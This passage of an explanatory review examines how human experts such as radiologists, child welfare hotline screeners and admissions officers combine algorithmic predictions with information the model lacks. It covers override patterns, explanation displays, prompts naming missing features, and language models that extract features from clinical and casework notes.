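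Radiologists also differ in how they weigh the AI's prediction against their own opinion, and 48 percent of participants did better on average with the AI. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. This makes sense because people cannot properly weigh a prediction against their own opinion if they misjudge how good that opinion is.

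### Dividing cases between people and AI

If people are bad at combining their knowledge with a prediction, an organization could stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to use the AI's prediction to assign each case of suspected airspace opacity to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. A radiologist's reading cost $10, and the researchers varied the assumed cost of a missed diagnosis.

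If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases in which the AI is uncertain, up to 51 percent, and should read most of these without seeing its prediction. When the AI was confident that the condition was absent, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone still did better. The researchers conclude that radiologists and the AI should mostly decide separate cases unless radiologists' errors can be corrected. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, about four fifths of cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

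These figures come from a calculation, and the radiologists never worked under such a rule. Agarwal and colleagues note that people who know how the system assigned a case may change how difficult they expect it to be. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives reason to take this seriously. The experiment compared clinicians who saw all of a model's predictions with clinicians who saw only a subset. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from over-relying on the model, but clinicians missed more cases of disease.

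The rule also works poorly when the model lacks a decisive fact, because it sends a case to a person only when the AI is uncertain. Nothing in the output of Meehl's equation showed that it lacked information about a broken leg. Likewise, the model would classify a family as a clear case even if its high score came from a father who is now in jail. Dividing cases by the AI's confidence works better in radiology, where the person and the AI mostly use the same image, than at a hotline, where the screener hears new information on every call.

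### Departures that follow the worker

If workers overrode scores only because of facts about the case, those who handled similar cases should override about equally often. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) tested this in Allegheny with 28,736 reports from December 2016 through December 2019. It compared 11 senior screeners, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) arrived and at least 300 after, with 16 junior screeners who had started after it arrived. Temporary staff handled the remaining quarter of reports.

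Senior and junior screeners saw almost the same average score, about 13, but the county investigated more of the senior screeners' reports at almost every score. After adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor, the gap in investigation rates was almost 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 points at a score of 20. The gap narrowed because junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely. Their investigation rate rose 1.1 percentage points with each extra point of score, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

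Outside information probably doesn't explain such a steady gap, because over thousands of reports both groups should have heard a similar mix of alarming and reassuring calls. It seems more likely that senior screeners had a lower cutoff for investigating, perhaps because they had spent years deciding without a score. But supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff. If those cases were more dangerous in ways that neither the score nor the records captured, they could explain part of the gap.

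Cheng and Chouldechova also found that experience made no visible difference to how well screeners compensated for the tool's faulty scores. Among reports without a "mandatory" flag, the investigation rate was about 14 or 15 percentage points higher when the score was understated, for every group of screeners. They did not measure whether senior or junior screeners made better decisions, so the study does not show which group others should imitate.

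Hospital records show even larger differences between individuals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large academic health system that uses AI to flag possible blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all. The average rejection rate fell from 30 percent in the first year to 12 percent by the second. Radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have become more willing to defer to it. These comparisons do not yet fully adjust for differences in the patients each radiologist saw.

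Radiologists who use an AI tool differently can also have the same override rate. Those who hovered over 8 percent of the AI's alerts agreed with 81 percent of its flags, and so did those who hovered over 45 percent. Radiologists in between agreed with 91 percent. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who hovered least were largely bypassing the tool, while those who hovered most were checking it carefully.

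A worker's cutoff can also shift over time, as it did for the bail judges who became stricter after someone on pretrial release committed a serious crime. A manager reviewing an override may therefore read a written reason about the family that is true but doesn't explain why the worker's decision differed from a colleague's.

### Arbitrary scores in college admissions

Comparing decisions with scores shows how often the two agree, but not how much the score influenced the decision. To measure that influence, a researcher has to change the score while keeping the case the same. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found an ethical way to do this at a highly selective American university. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission from the same kinds of information, one trained on the previous year's applicants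 and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, so neither score was clearly the wrong one to show.

For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. Scores ran from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2 percent of applicants, and when they differed, the average gap was about two points. Officers also had the full application, including recommendation letters that neither model used. The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and no applicant was admitted or rejected automatically based on the score.

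Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted 4.4 percent of those whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points has a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not have consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and they rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But because the university admitted only about 4 percent of these applicants, seeing the higher score could have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter without the study detecting it.

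The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have relied on it broadly while ignoring differences of a point or two. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because an officer who took a 9 seriously but treated an 8 as much the same would produce similar results to one who never looked at the score.

Giving the score little weight would not necessarily have been a mistake. The models were trained to imitate the university's past decisions using information in the application. An officer who has read the whole application has already seen nearly all the information behind the score, so the score should hardly change the officer's estimate, just as it should not have changed the estimate of the screener who had read the family's file. A busy officer who has only skimmed the application would have more reason to use it. The university has no outcome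 to show which applicants it should have admitted, so the study cannot test whether the officers were right.

The experiment also shows why agreement with a score is weak evidence of reliance on it. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, yet changing the score made little difference. Officers mostly admitted high-scoring applicants for the same strengths that had earned them high scores. Similarly, junior screeners' closer agreement with the AFST in Allegheny may mean that they relied on it more, or only that their own assessments of families' records were closer to its scores.

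Experts can also rely heavily on a tool. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Some drop is unavoidable, because anyone who gives a usually reliable tool its proper weight will follow some of its mistakes. But these radiologists often accepted the wrong answer even with the image in front of them. The AI had suggested a specific rating for the image they were judging, whereas the admissions officers saw only a rough ranking and had to make the decision from the application.

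## What should a tool show so that workers can see what it cannot know?

Designers who want people to use a prediction sensibly often add an explanation, usually a list of the features that raised or lowered the score. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, describe SHAP, a common method for producing such lists. SHAP finds a feature's contribution by calculating how much the prediction changes when the model gets that feature's value, then averaging the change over all the orders in which the model could receive its features.

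Suppose a model uses only two features, a family's history with the agency and the age of the youngest child. Its average prediction is a 10 percent chance of removal. For one family, the history alone raises the prediction to 25 percent, the child's age alone raises it to 14 percent, and both together raise it to 31 percent. The history adds 15 points if it is counted first and 17 if it is counted second, so its contribution is the average, 16. The child's age adds 4 or 6 points, so its contribution is 5. Together they account for the whole 21-point difference between this family's prediction and the average.

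Suppose a grandmother has moved in to look after the children, and only the caller knows. The explanation still lists 16 points for the history and 5 for the child's age. The contributions always add up to the full difference, however much information the model lacks, so nothing in the list suggests that a fact is missing.

Adding the missing features to the list is not enough. Guo and colleagues tested one display that included two features the model did not have, each shown with a $0 effect on the predicted price of a house. A reader could not tell these zeros from the zero of a feature that the model used but that made no difference for that house. Explanations can also do harm. Holstein and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations led people to rely on an AI even when it made large errors that they might otherwise have noticed.

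### Naming the missing features

A more direct remedy is to tell people which features the model lacks. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 664 people in the United States, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, Nextdoor and Facebook groups for home buyers and property investors. Each participant estimated the sale prices of 24 houses. They saw eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that used only five of them. The researchers withheld from the model the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's material and finish, the three facts that individually best predicted price. Without them, the model's accuracy was about 70 percent instead of 81 percent.

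Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 estimates. They got no feedback on the last 12, which the researchers used for the main results. For half the houses, a model with all eight facts would have predicted a higher price, and for the other half a lower one, so nobody could succeed just by raising every prediction.

One group got no prompt about the missing features. A second got a single prompt at the start that named them. A third got that prompt plus a reminder with every house, which highlighted the three features in yellow and suggested considering them.

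The reminders changed how people made their estimates. Holstein and colleagues fitted a formula to participants' guesses, using the model's prediction and the three missing features. The formula's mean squared error was about half as large for the group with reminders, which means that these participants combined the prediction and the missing features more consistently. The whole change came from people who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale. Without reminders, many of them seem to have ignored the prediction and priced the house themselves. One, who had seen only the early prompt, wrote that the predictions did not help at all, "especially since they were missing information."

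A participant who got reminders described a better method, which was to start from the prediction, assume it reflected one or two bathrooms and average materials, and adjust the price from there. A model that lacks the number of bathrooms in effect assumes the typical number for houses with the same recorded features, so a person should correct only for the difference from that number. If newer houses usually have two bathrooms, the model already predicts a higher price for a new house, and someone who adds the full value of a second bathroom counts part of it twice.

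The reminders did not clearly make estimates more accurate. People in all three groups were more accurate than the model, on average by $17,466 per house without prompts, $15,560 with the single prompt and $20,226 with reminders. The $2,760 advantage of reminders over no prompts could be due to chance, but the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit.

The single early prompt seems to have made less experienced people slightly less accurate, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the prompt lowered these people's trust in the model without helping them use it. Reminders about the specific features appeared to prevent this. Many agencies explain a tool's limits in a training session, which is equivalent to a single early prompt. Douglas County did this, and some of its caseworkers still misjudged what information the model used.

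The reminders may have added little because participants could find out what they needed without them. Participants had only eight facts to scan, and feedback showed which ones the model was missing. Across all groups, 80 percent mentioned at least one missing feature when they explained their method. A hotline screener has far more information to read and rarely learns how a case turned out, so reminders could help more there. They could also do more harm, because a screener who overcorrects would not find out.

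The prompt named the type of heating, the rating of materials and the number of bathrooms in the same way, although some would have improved the model much more than others. Adding the type of heating improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Heating predicted price well on its own, but the model's other features already provided most of the same information. Adding the rating of materials improved accuracy by about 6 points, and the number of bathrooms by almost 5 more. During training, less experienced participants who had seen a prompt tried to use the heating, and stopped only after feedback showed that it was not much use.

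A designer can check for this overlap with house prices, but not with facts that nobody records. If a county doesn't record what callers say about grandmothers, it cannot calculate how much these remarks add to a family's history. A prompt about these remarks could therefore encourage the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of when AI assistance helps, centered on this overlap and on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows.

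### Naming the features the model uses

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) studied one way people misuse what they know, which the researchers call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful information that it lacks.

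For example, an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A shop manager knows that the first will be in a promotion that should add 40 units, but has no extra information about the second. The manager's own forecasts are 150 and 80. The manager averages these with the algorithm's forecasts and gets 125 and 90, but the best forecasts would be 140 and 100. The manager has relied too much on the algorithm for the first product and too little for the second. No single weight works for both, because the algorithm's forecast should get a weight of 20 percent for the first product and 100 percent for the second.

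Averaging a worker's estimate with the model's does the most damage when the model lacks a rare and decisive fact. Someone who knows that Professor X has a broken leg might put the chance of a trip to the movies at 2 percent. Averaging that with the equation's 90 percent gives 46 percent, which is far too high.

In the researchers' first online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight when combining it with their own, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, participants who learned which features the algorithm used were better at choosing when to depart from it, and their error fell by 25 percent. They did not need to know how the algorithm combined the features. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and toward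 using only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction. This reduced error by 34 percent.

These results are much more encouraging than those for house prices. One likely reason is that the missing features mattered for nearly every house, so a person who had learned to add money for good materials and subtract it for poor ones could do the same each time. In the demand experiments, participants had valuable private information for only some predictions, so they also had to recognize when to leave the algorithm's number unchanged, and knowing the algorithm's inputs helps with that. The group without prompts may also have learned from the feedback on house prices most of what a prompt could have told them. The two sets of results may differ less than they seem to, since the estimate for reminders was favorable but imprecise. Nobody has tested these explanations by running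 both kinds of task in one experiment.

Hotline work is more like the demand task. Every call contains information the model lacks, but only some calls contain a fact, such as a father's absence, that should change the estimate.

When the screen shows eight facts, naming the three the model lacks also reveals the five it uses. The two lists are very different at a hotline, where the developers can list every input because they chose them, but only the missing facts they have thought of. A broken leg would not be among those. This is a reason to show workers the inputs, even if the screen also names some common gaps.

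A full list of inputs may be too long to read. The Douglas County model, for example, has 460. Grouping them shortens the list but can mislead. A caseworker who saw the heading "criminal justice records" would not know whether the model uses the parents' records or only the child's, a point that workers in both counties got wrong. Even a clear list has limited value if people combine information badly. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues did so even though they knew what the AI used.

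### What Allegheny's workers asked for

The researchers who watched Allegheny's screeners at work also interviewed twelve screeners and supervisors about ten possible changes to the AFST's screen (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do I Care What’s Similar?*). The interviews took place during working hours, and not everyone had time to discuss every idea.

One sketch listed the main factors behind a score next to factors the AFST had not considered. Six of the eight people who saw it thought it would help. A supervisor said workers would have better evidence for an override if the factors behind a high score had little relevance to the family. A screener wanted to see only unusual factors, because screeners gather the family's records before they run the tool.

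Workers also wanted to see the details behind the labels. When one sketch listed a referral as the mother's fourth, a screener immediately asked what was in the reports, since all four could be about the same incident. A link to the reports would let the screener check. The model counts four reports either way, so the screener could learn something the model cannot use, even though the reports are among its inputs.

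The list appealed partly because it would help workers defend their decisions. The same supervisor said that knowing which factors had gone into the score would help justify disagreeing with it. But caseworkers in Douglas County usually looked for faults in a score only after it had surprised them, so a permanent list of missing facts could be a problem. It would give them an objection that applies to every score, whether or not the missing facts matter for the family in question.

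All eight people who discussed changing the inputs to see a new score liked the idea. They wanted to leave out relatives who had died or no longer had contact with the child, and one supervisor wanted to discount a father's time in jail ten years earlier. Two screeners worried at first that they lacked the training to change inputs or might introduce bias. Workers suggested showing the supervisor both the original and adjusted scores and requiring a written reason for the change.

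The workers' proposal would make a correction visible, but the correction could be the wrong size and make the score wrong in a new way. If a screener removes an absent father from the report, the model gives its estimate for families with no father listed, who may differ from families whose father is in jail. The model would also still have no information about a step-parent who has moved in.

Workers had mixed reactions to a sketch that showed the score's uncertainty as a curve over a range of possible scores. One screener thought a family might belong at the lower end of the range if earlier reports had not been confirmed, and at the upper end if more of them had. Two supervisors said they would use only the curve's peak. A range also cannot reveal a particular missing fact. Meehl's sociologist would have calculated the same range for Professor X before and after the broken leg.

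Workers were more receptive to a note explaining why a case was unusual. A screener recalled a child with serious behavioral health problems who had a low score, apparently because the child had been treated in another county. Staff sent the report for investigation anyway. Software can detect some such gaps, such as a family with no records before last year, but it cannot supply the missing history. One supervisor saw no need for these notes, because supervisors can already see from a report that something is unusual.

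The researchers also showed workers what had happened in similar past cases. Six of nine thought this would be at least somewhat useful, but one supervisor objected, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Any prediction about a family depends on experience with other families, so the objection goes too far. But it has some force here, because the researchers' software chose similar cases by comparing the AFST's own inputs. It could match a family that has a grandmother's help with families that have no help, and the display would then leave out the same information as the score.

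All five people the researchers asked about the tool's purpose agreed that it predicts a different kind of risk from the one they assess. This difference would remain even if the model had every fact about the family, so the screen should show which outcome the tool predicts and over what period.

Feedback might help screeners learn which of their overrides were right, as it helped participants price houses. Four of six workers thought feedback on their past decisions would help them. Two did not want it, and feared that managers would use it against them. A supervisor proposed counting only what happens within 90 days, because later removals may result from events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a mother's death. It is also hard to decide what counts as a good result. A screener pointed out that removal can be the right outcome for a child in severe danger, but at other times is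 what an investigation should prevent.

These interviews show what workers find understandable and would probably read. They are weak evidence of what would improve decisions, because the workers were judging sketches, and people can like a display that makes them less accurate.

### Practice instead of a new screen

Workers could also learn about a model's blind spots through practice. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomized online experiment in which novices practiced screening child maltreatment reports with an AI's help, at an accelerated pace and with nothing at stake. The researchers wanted to teach critical use, their term for the skill of weighing an AI's prediction against knowledge that only the human has.

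With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI much as experienced workers did. Their written explanations showed that they used the story of each case, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

Reasoning like experienced workers is a doubtful standard, since nobody has established that Allegheny's senior screeners made better decisions than its junior ones. Kawakami and colleagues judged how people reason because no single outcome captures everything a child protection screener is trying to achieve. That is a fair reason, but a trainee who copied experienced workers' bad habits would also score well.

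### Finding where each side adds information

A designer could choose what to show more carefully by first measuring what the worker and the model each contribute. Guo and colleagues do this by asking how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from an extra piece of information. Let D be the information that an existing prediction or decision contains, V the extra information, and R the best average result anyone could achieve with what is in the brackets. The value of V is then:

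R(D and V) − R(D)

They illustrate the approach with an umbrella example. Getting caught in the rain without an umbrella is a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. Someone who knows only this should always carry the umbrella, for an average loss of 30 a day. An app forecasts rain on 50 days and is right on 35 of them, but misses the other 5 rainy days. Following the app reduces the average loss to 12.5 a day. A gardener who can recognize those 5 days from the sky would reduce it further to 7.5, so the gardener's knowledge is worth 5 a day to someone who has the app. A gardener who always agreed with the app would not reduce the loss any further, however accurate both were.

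This gives an upper limit on how much workers could add, because it assumes that someone combines the information perfectly. The swapping test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency physicians can detect that workers add something, but not how much. Estimating the limit also requires outcomes for the cases under study, so it would run into the selective labels problem at a hotline or in a bail court.

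Guo and colleagues applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. Radiologists' written reports added information to the predictions of all five AI models, and each model added information to the reports. The researchers also reanalyzed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15 percent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their judgments contained only about 30 percent, so they did not use much of the information in those predictions.

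The researchers then used the measure to improve an explanation. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features, but the researchers had labeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that people could make little sense of them. One AI model used all six features, and another of similar accuracy used only the four that people could understand. Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a SHAP list, and some saw a SHAP list that highlighted the features that gave the model information people usually lacked. The researchers chose the highlights using estimates they had already collected from other people.

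With the six-feature model, the prediction alone reduced participants' average error by 6.0 percentage points. Adding the ordinary SHAP list made no real difference (5.9 points), but with the highlights the reduction was 6.9 points. Highlights did not help with the four-feature model, where the reduction was 5.3 points, compared with an average of 6.0 across all that model's displays. Highlights may distract people when the model has little to add.

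These highlights mark where the model adds to a person's knowledge, so they could help a screener who is too quick to dismiss a score. They would not help a screener who has just heard that the father is in jail. For those cases, the tool would need to show that workers often know something important that it lacks. In Kesavan and Kushwaha's car parts experiment, merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, so a screen could flag those products for merchants to check more closely. Guo and colleagues built the information gap into their experiment and say that researchers still need to test the method where people have private information of their own.

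### Showing facts instead of a score

A tool could also give no prediction. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyzes a tool that picks out a few facts from a long file and leaves the judgment to the reader. For instance, a hiring manager would see the most relevant parts of an application, and a doctor would see the key entries in a medical record. Readers can check these facts and combine them with what they already know, which is harder to do with a single number. The screener who wanted to know what was in the mother's four reports was asking for something similar.

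Which facts a tool should show depends on how readers interpret what it leaves out. If a tool highlights a parent's criminal record whenever it is serious, a sophisticated reader who sees no mention of a record concludes that there is probably nothing serious. A naive reader doesn't consider why the record was left out and assumes the average for similar parents. Guo and Spiess prove that a rule for selecting facts that is designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones, and that finding the best rule for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable. They recommend designing for naive readers.

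In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. The reader also did better with ten chosen facts than with all 43 facts other than the price, because some true facts lead a naive reader to the wrong conclusion.

The simulation involved no people, and the theory makes the task easier than it would be at a hotline. In the main model, the best decision depends only on features available to the algorithm, so the algorithm could compute that decision and select facts that lead the reader to it. Guo and Spiess discuss private information as an extension. At a hotline, nobody knows what will happen to the child when the call comes in. A tool that shows facts could also cause double counting if it highlights something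 the screener has already read.

### A sample screen for one report

The following text is an illustration. The county, the tool, the family and the figures are invented.

For a family reported for neglect, a screening tool could show a score of 17 out of 20 and explain that courts removed about 20 of every 100 past children with this score within two years. It would state that the score does not measure immediate danger. It would list the records used: earlier reports to this county's hotline, both parents' stays in the county jail, the children's ages, and the general type of today's allegation. It would also link to the records that raised the score most, which were four earlier reports about the mother and the father's time in jail in 2025. A note would flag a possible gap, because the family moved here in 2024 and the tool has no records from other counties. The tool would then list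 what it did not use: the details of today's call, who lives with the children now, whether each adult on the report still sees them, and any help the family is getting. Before making a recommendation, workers would answer whether they know anything about the family that the listed records do not contain. If not, they would leave the risk estimate unchanged. If so, they would write down what they know, how they know it, and whether it makes removal more or less likely and by how much.

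The best evidence is for the list of records and the final questions, which resemble what Balakrishnan and colleagues tested in their second and third experiments. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* also proves that, when people's judgments contain random error, asking them how far to adjust an estimate based on their private information leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast. But this work concerns numerical forecasts, and a caller's remark about a grandmother is much harder to convert into a number than a sales promotion is.

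Holstein and colleagues tested reminders similar to the list of unused facts, and these changed how people made their estimates without clearly improving them. Participants saw the facts the model lacked in a table, whereas a screener has to remember them from the call or ask for them. Holstein and colleagues warn that asking experts to explain their reasons can push them toward reasons that are easy to state but less reliable. Prompting a worker to consider impressions, such as a parent's emotional state, could also increase bias if the worker tends to misread people from another background.

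The links, the note about other counties and the statement about immediate danger respond to what Allegheny's workers said they wanted, but nobody has tested whether these features improve decisions. Douglas County's tool already showed the percentage of children removed at each score, and caseworkers did not discuss it. In the Colorado trial, teams knew that the score left out the current allegation and may have paid more attention to the allegation as a result, but the researchers did not vary what teams knew about the model.

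A county could test the whole screen much as the Colorado researchers tested their score, by randomly assigning families to the new version or the old one. It would need to look at more than the total number of overrides, because a new screen that works should lead workers to depart from the score more often when a call brings relevant new information about the family and less often when it does not.

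## Can the missing information be put into the model, and who should be free to override?

If screeners keep learning something useful that the model lacks, a county can record it and add it to the model as a feature, or leave it with the screeners and set rules for when they may override the score. Recording works best for facts that come up often, such as who lives with the child. A county that records these well will still need override rules, because some facts will be as rare as Professor X's broken leg.

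### Asking workers for a number

The most direct way to get a worker's knowledge into a model is to ask for it as a number. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong) recommends asking workers how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast to account for information only they have, instead of asking them for a complete forecast.

An algorithm can learn more from a manager's adjustment than from the manager's complete forecast. Let X be the sales that the shared data imply, and V the effect of what only the manager knows. A complete forecast contains the manager's errors about both X and V. The algorithm can subtract X, but it cannot remove the manager's error about X. Suppose V typically moves sales by 20 units, and the manager is typically off by 20 units on X and 10 on V. Without the manager's input, the algorithm's typical error is 20 units. Making the best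 use of the complete forecast reduces that error to about 15 units, while making the best use of the adjustment alone reduces it to about 9.

If the manager's typical error in judging V rises to 20 units, the two results are about 16 and 14, so the choice of question matters less. Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same pattern in their models: the advantage of asking for the adjustment grows with people's errors on the shared data, shrinks with their errors on private information, and disappears for someone who is perfectly consistent. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

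A hotline could likewise ask screeners how much the call raises or lowers a family's risk, instead of how dangerous the family seems. The model could then learn from past cases how much weight to give their answers, which would make it less likely to count the family's history twice. But screeners who have already read the file may find it hard to judge the call separately, and the model can learn the right weight only from cases where the county knows what happened to the child.

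The answers can also be used in other ways. In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023) trained a model by repeatedly reweighting human judgments and the model's own predictions. This was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast or adding their judgment as an ordinary input. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) used experts' judgments selectively, to separate cases that look the same to the algorithm. An expert whose judgment is poor overall could still help with some of these cases.

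### Forms that disagree with the notes

Child welfare agencies have long used forms to turn caseworkers' knowledge into data. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) examined how well this works for the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 American states have adopted. They used data on 2,000 cases from Washington State, where caseworkers had filled in the form and also written notes, which an earlier research team had coded for the same kinds of risk.

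The form often omitted problems that the notes described. It showed no risk from an unsafe home in 32 percent of the cases where the notes described one. The figure was 27 percent for economic hardship and 23 percent for a lack of basic resources, but only 4 percent for medical evidence of neglect. The form sometimes showed more risk than the notes. Among children whose notes indicated that they could protect themselves, 45 percent had at least a moderate risk rating on that item.

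The same caseworker produced both records, so these discrepancies are not disagreements between people. They also don't show that the notes were right, since Saxena and colleagues point out that the caseworker may have misremembered something or the risk may have changed during the assessment. They also note that a form could correctly record that someone sexually abused a child, while the notes explain that the main caregiver has since acted to protect the child. A model that uses only the form would miss the caregiver's action, which matters more for what the agency should do next.

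Some of the form's ratings are also opinions. The rating of the caregiver's cooperation with the agency was the strongest predictor of a child's overall risk rating. Each one-point worsening raised the odds of a finding of further risk by about 52 percent. This could mean that uncooperative parents are more dangerous, or that caseworkers who dislike a parent give worse ratings across the form. If a county includes the cooperation rating in a model, a later screener who distrusts the same parent may count one caseworker's impression twice.

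Notes are not necessarily a better basis for prediction. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which of 277 families at a Midwestern agency would get their children back. Their software sorted the words in each family's notes into 19 topics. The best model using only these topics identified 36 percent of the families that were not reunited, compared with 17 percent for the best model using only scores from risk forms.

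Those percentages are 5 of 14 families and 1 of 6, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The topic model also wrongly flagged 16 of the 70 families that were reunited. In all it flagged a quarter of the families, and a random quarter would have included three or four of the 14. Combining the topics with the form scores did not help.

### Language models that read the notes

Sorting words into topics discards most of what a sentence means. A language model can answer a specific question about a note, such as whether the patient's cough is weak. Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, used such answers to predict which patients would die or go back on a ventilator within seven days of coming off one. This happened to about 20 percent of the 3,243 patients, who came from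 three hospitals in Washington State.

Researchers used a small language model, Llama 3, to turn respiratory therapists' free-text notes on patients' coughs, secretions and breathing into features. They added these features to statistical models that already used vital signs, laboratory tests and ventilator settings. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model would give a higher risk to a patient who did badly than to one who did well. The notes raised this chance by 1.9 percentage points for the best models, and by 5.1 points for models trained only on patients who had notes.

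The notes therefore contained useful information that the other data lacked, but the overall gain was small. One reason is that therapists left a lot out. A weak cough is a well-established warning sign, but the language model found cough strength mentioned for only 11 percent of patients. The statistical model treated everyone else as halfway between weak and strong. A better language model would make fewer reading errors, but it could not supply details that therapists never wrote down.

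Designers can also have a language model read the whole record instead of choosing features in advance. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict later events from earlier notes. The trained model did much better than the same model without this training, and slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. This approach could handle some broken-leg cases, because a language model can apply general knowledge to rare facts. But someone has to write the fact down, and clinical notes also contain a lot of autofilled, templated and repeated text, so a standard phrase such as "no distress" may appear whether or not anyone checked.

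Having the model read all the notes also makes it harder for workers to know which information it has used. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes a system that converts notes into a list of questions and answers and uses the answers to predict death in intensive care. The predictions were somewhat less accurate, probably because the conversion lost information, but people could inspect the answers. A screener who can see "Grandmother in the home: yes" knows not to lower the score again because of her, and doesn't have to guess whether the model used that detail from the notes.

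*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child protection agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. The researchers used a language model to find notes about the goals in each family's service plan. The model could help track progress and flag departures from the plan, but it failed to detect what caseworkers would most have wanted help with, the developments that take social work training to recognize.

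Phone calls are another source of missing information, and software already analyzes them on a large scale in other industries. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 call center workers in Britain. In telecoms and finance, 81 percent said their employer constantly recorded their voices, typically with software that analyzes the sentiment of the call. These systems show that a hotline could turn every call into data, but they rate the employee, so they are not evidence that a transcript would improve predictions about the caller's family.

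Better predictions from notes or calls would not show how much workers still know that the model lacks. A hospital could test for this remaining knowledge by repeating the swapping test that Alur and colleagues used on emergency physicians, this time with pairs of patients who also match on everything the language model found in their notes. If physicians still passed, they would have useful information that the model did not get from the notes.

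### Why some information will stay outside

A transcript contains only what the caller mentions or the screener asks about. If neither brings up a grandmother, the model cannot tell whether she is absent or just wasn't mentioned. Standard questions would help capture common facts, but nobody can write a question for every rare one.

The law bars other facts from the model, and such limits are harder to apply to free text. A developer can leave a column for race out of a database, but a caseworker's notes may reveal a family's ethnicity through names, languages or a mention of their church. Notes may also describe a report that the agency has since had to expunge. European Union law specially protects data on matters such as ethnic origin and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more organizations use such data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only in exceptional cases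 and where strictly necessary. It does not give them a general right to use the data to improve predictions.

People may also change what they record once it affects a score. Wisconsin's foster care workers altered their ratings to get the payments and services they wanted. In the Midwestern study, parents filled in one of the risk forms, and most wanted their children back. Caseworkers filled in the other, and their team's main aim was to reunite families. Moon and colleagues suggest that parents and caseworkers both had reasons to give favorable scores, which may be why the forms predicted so little.

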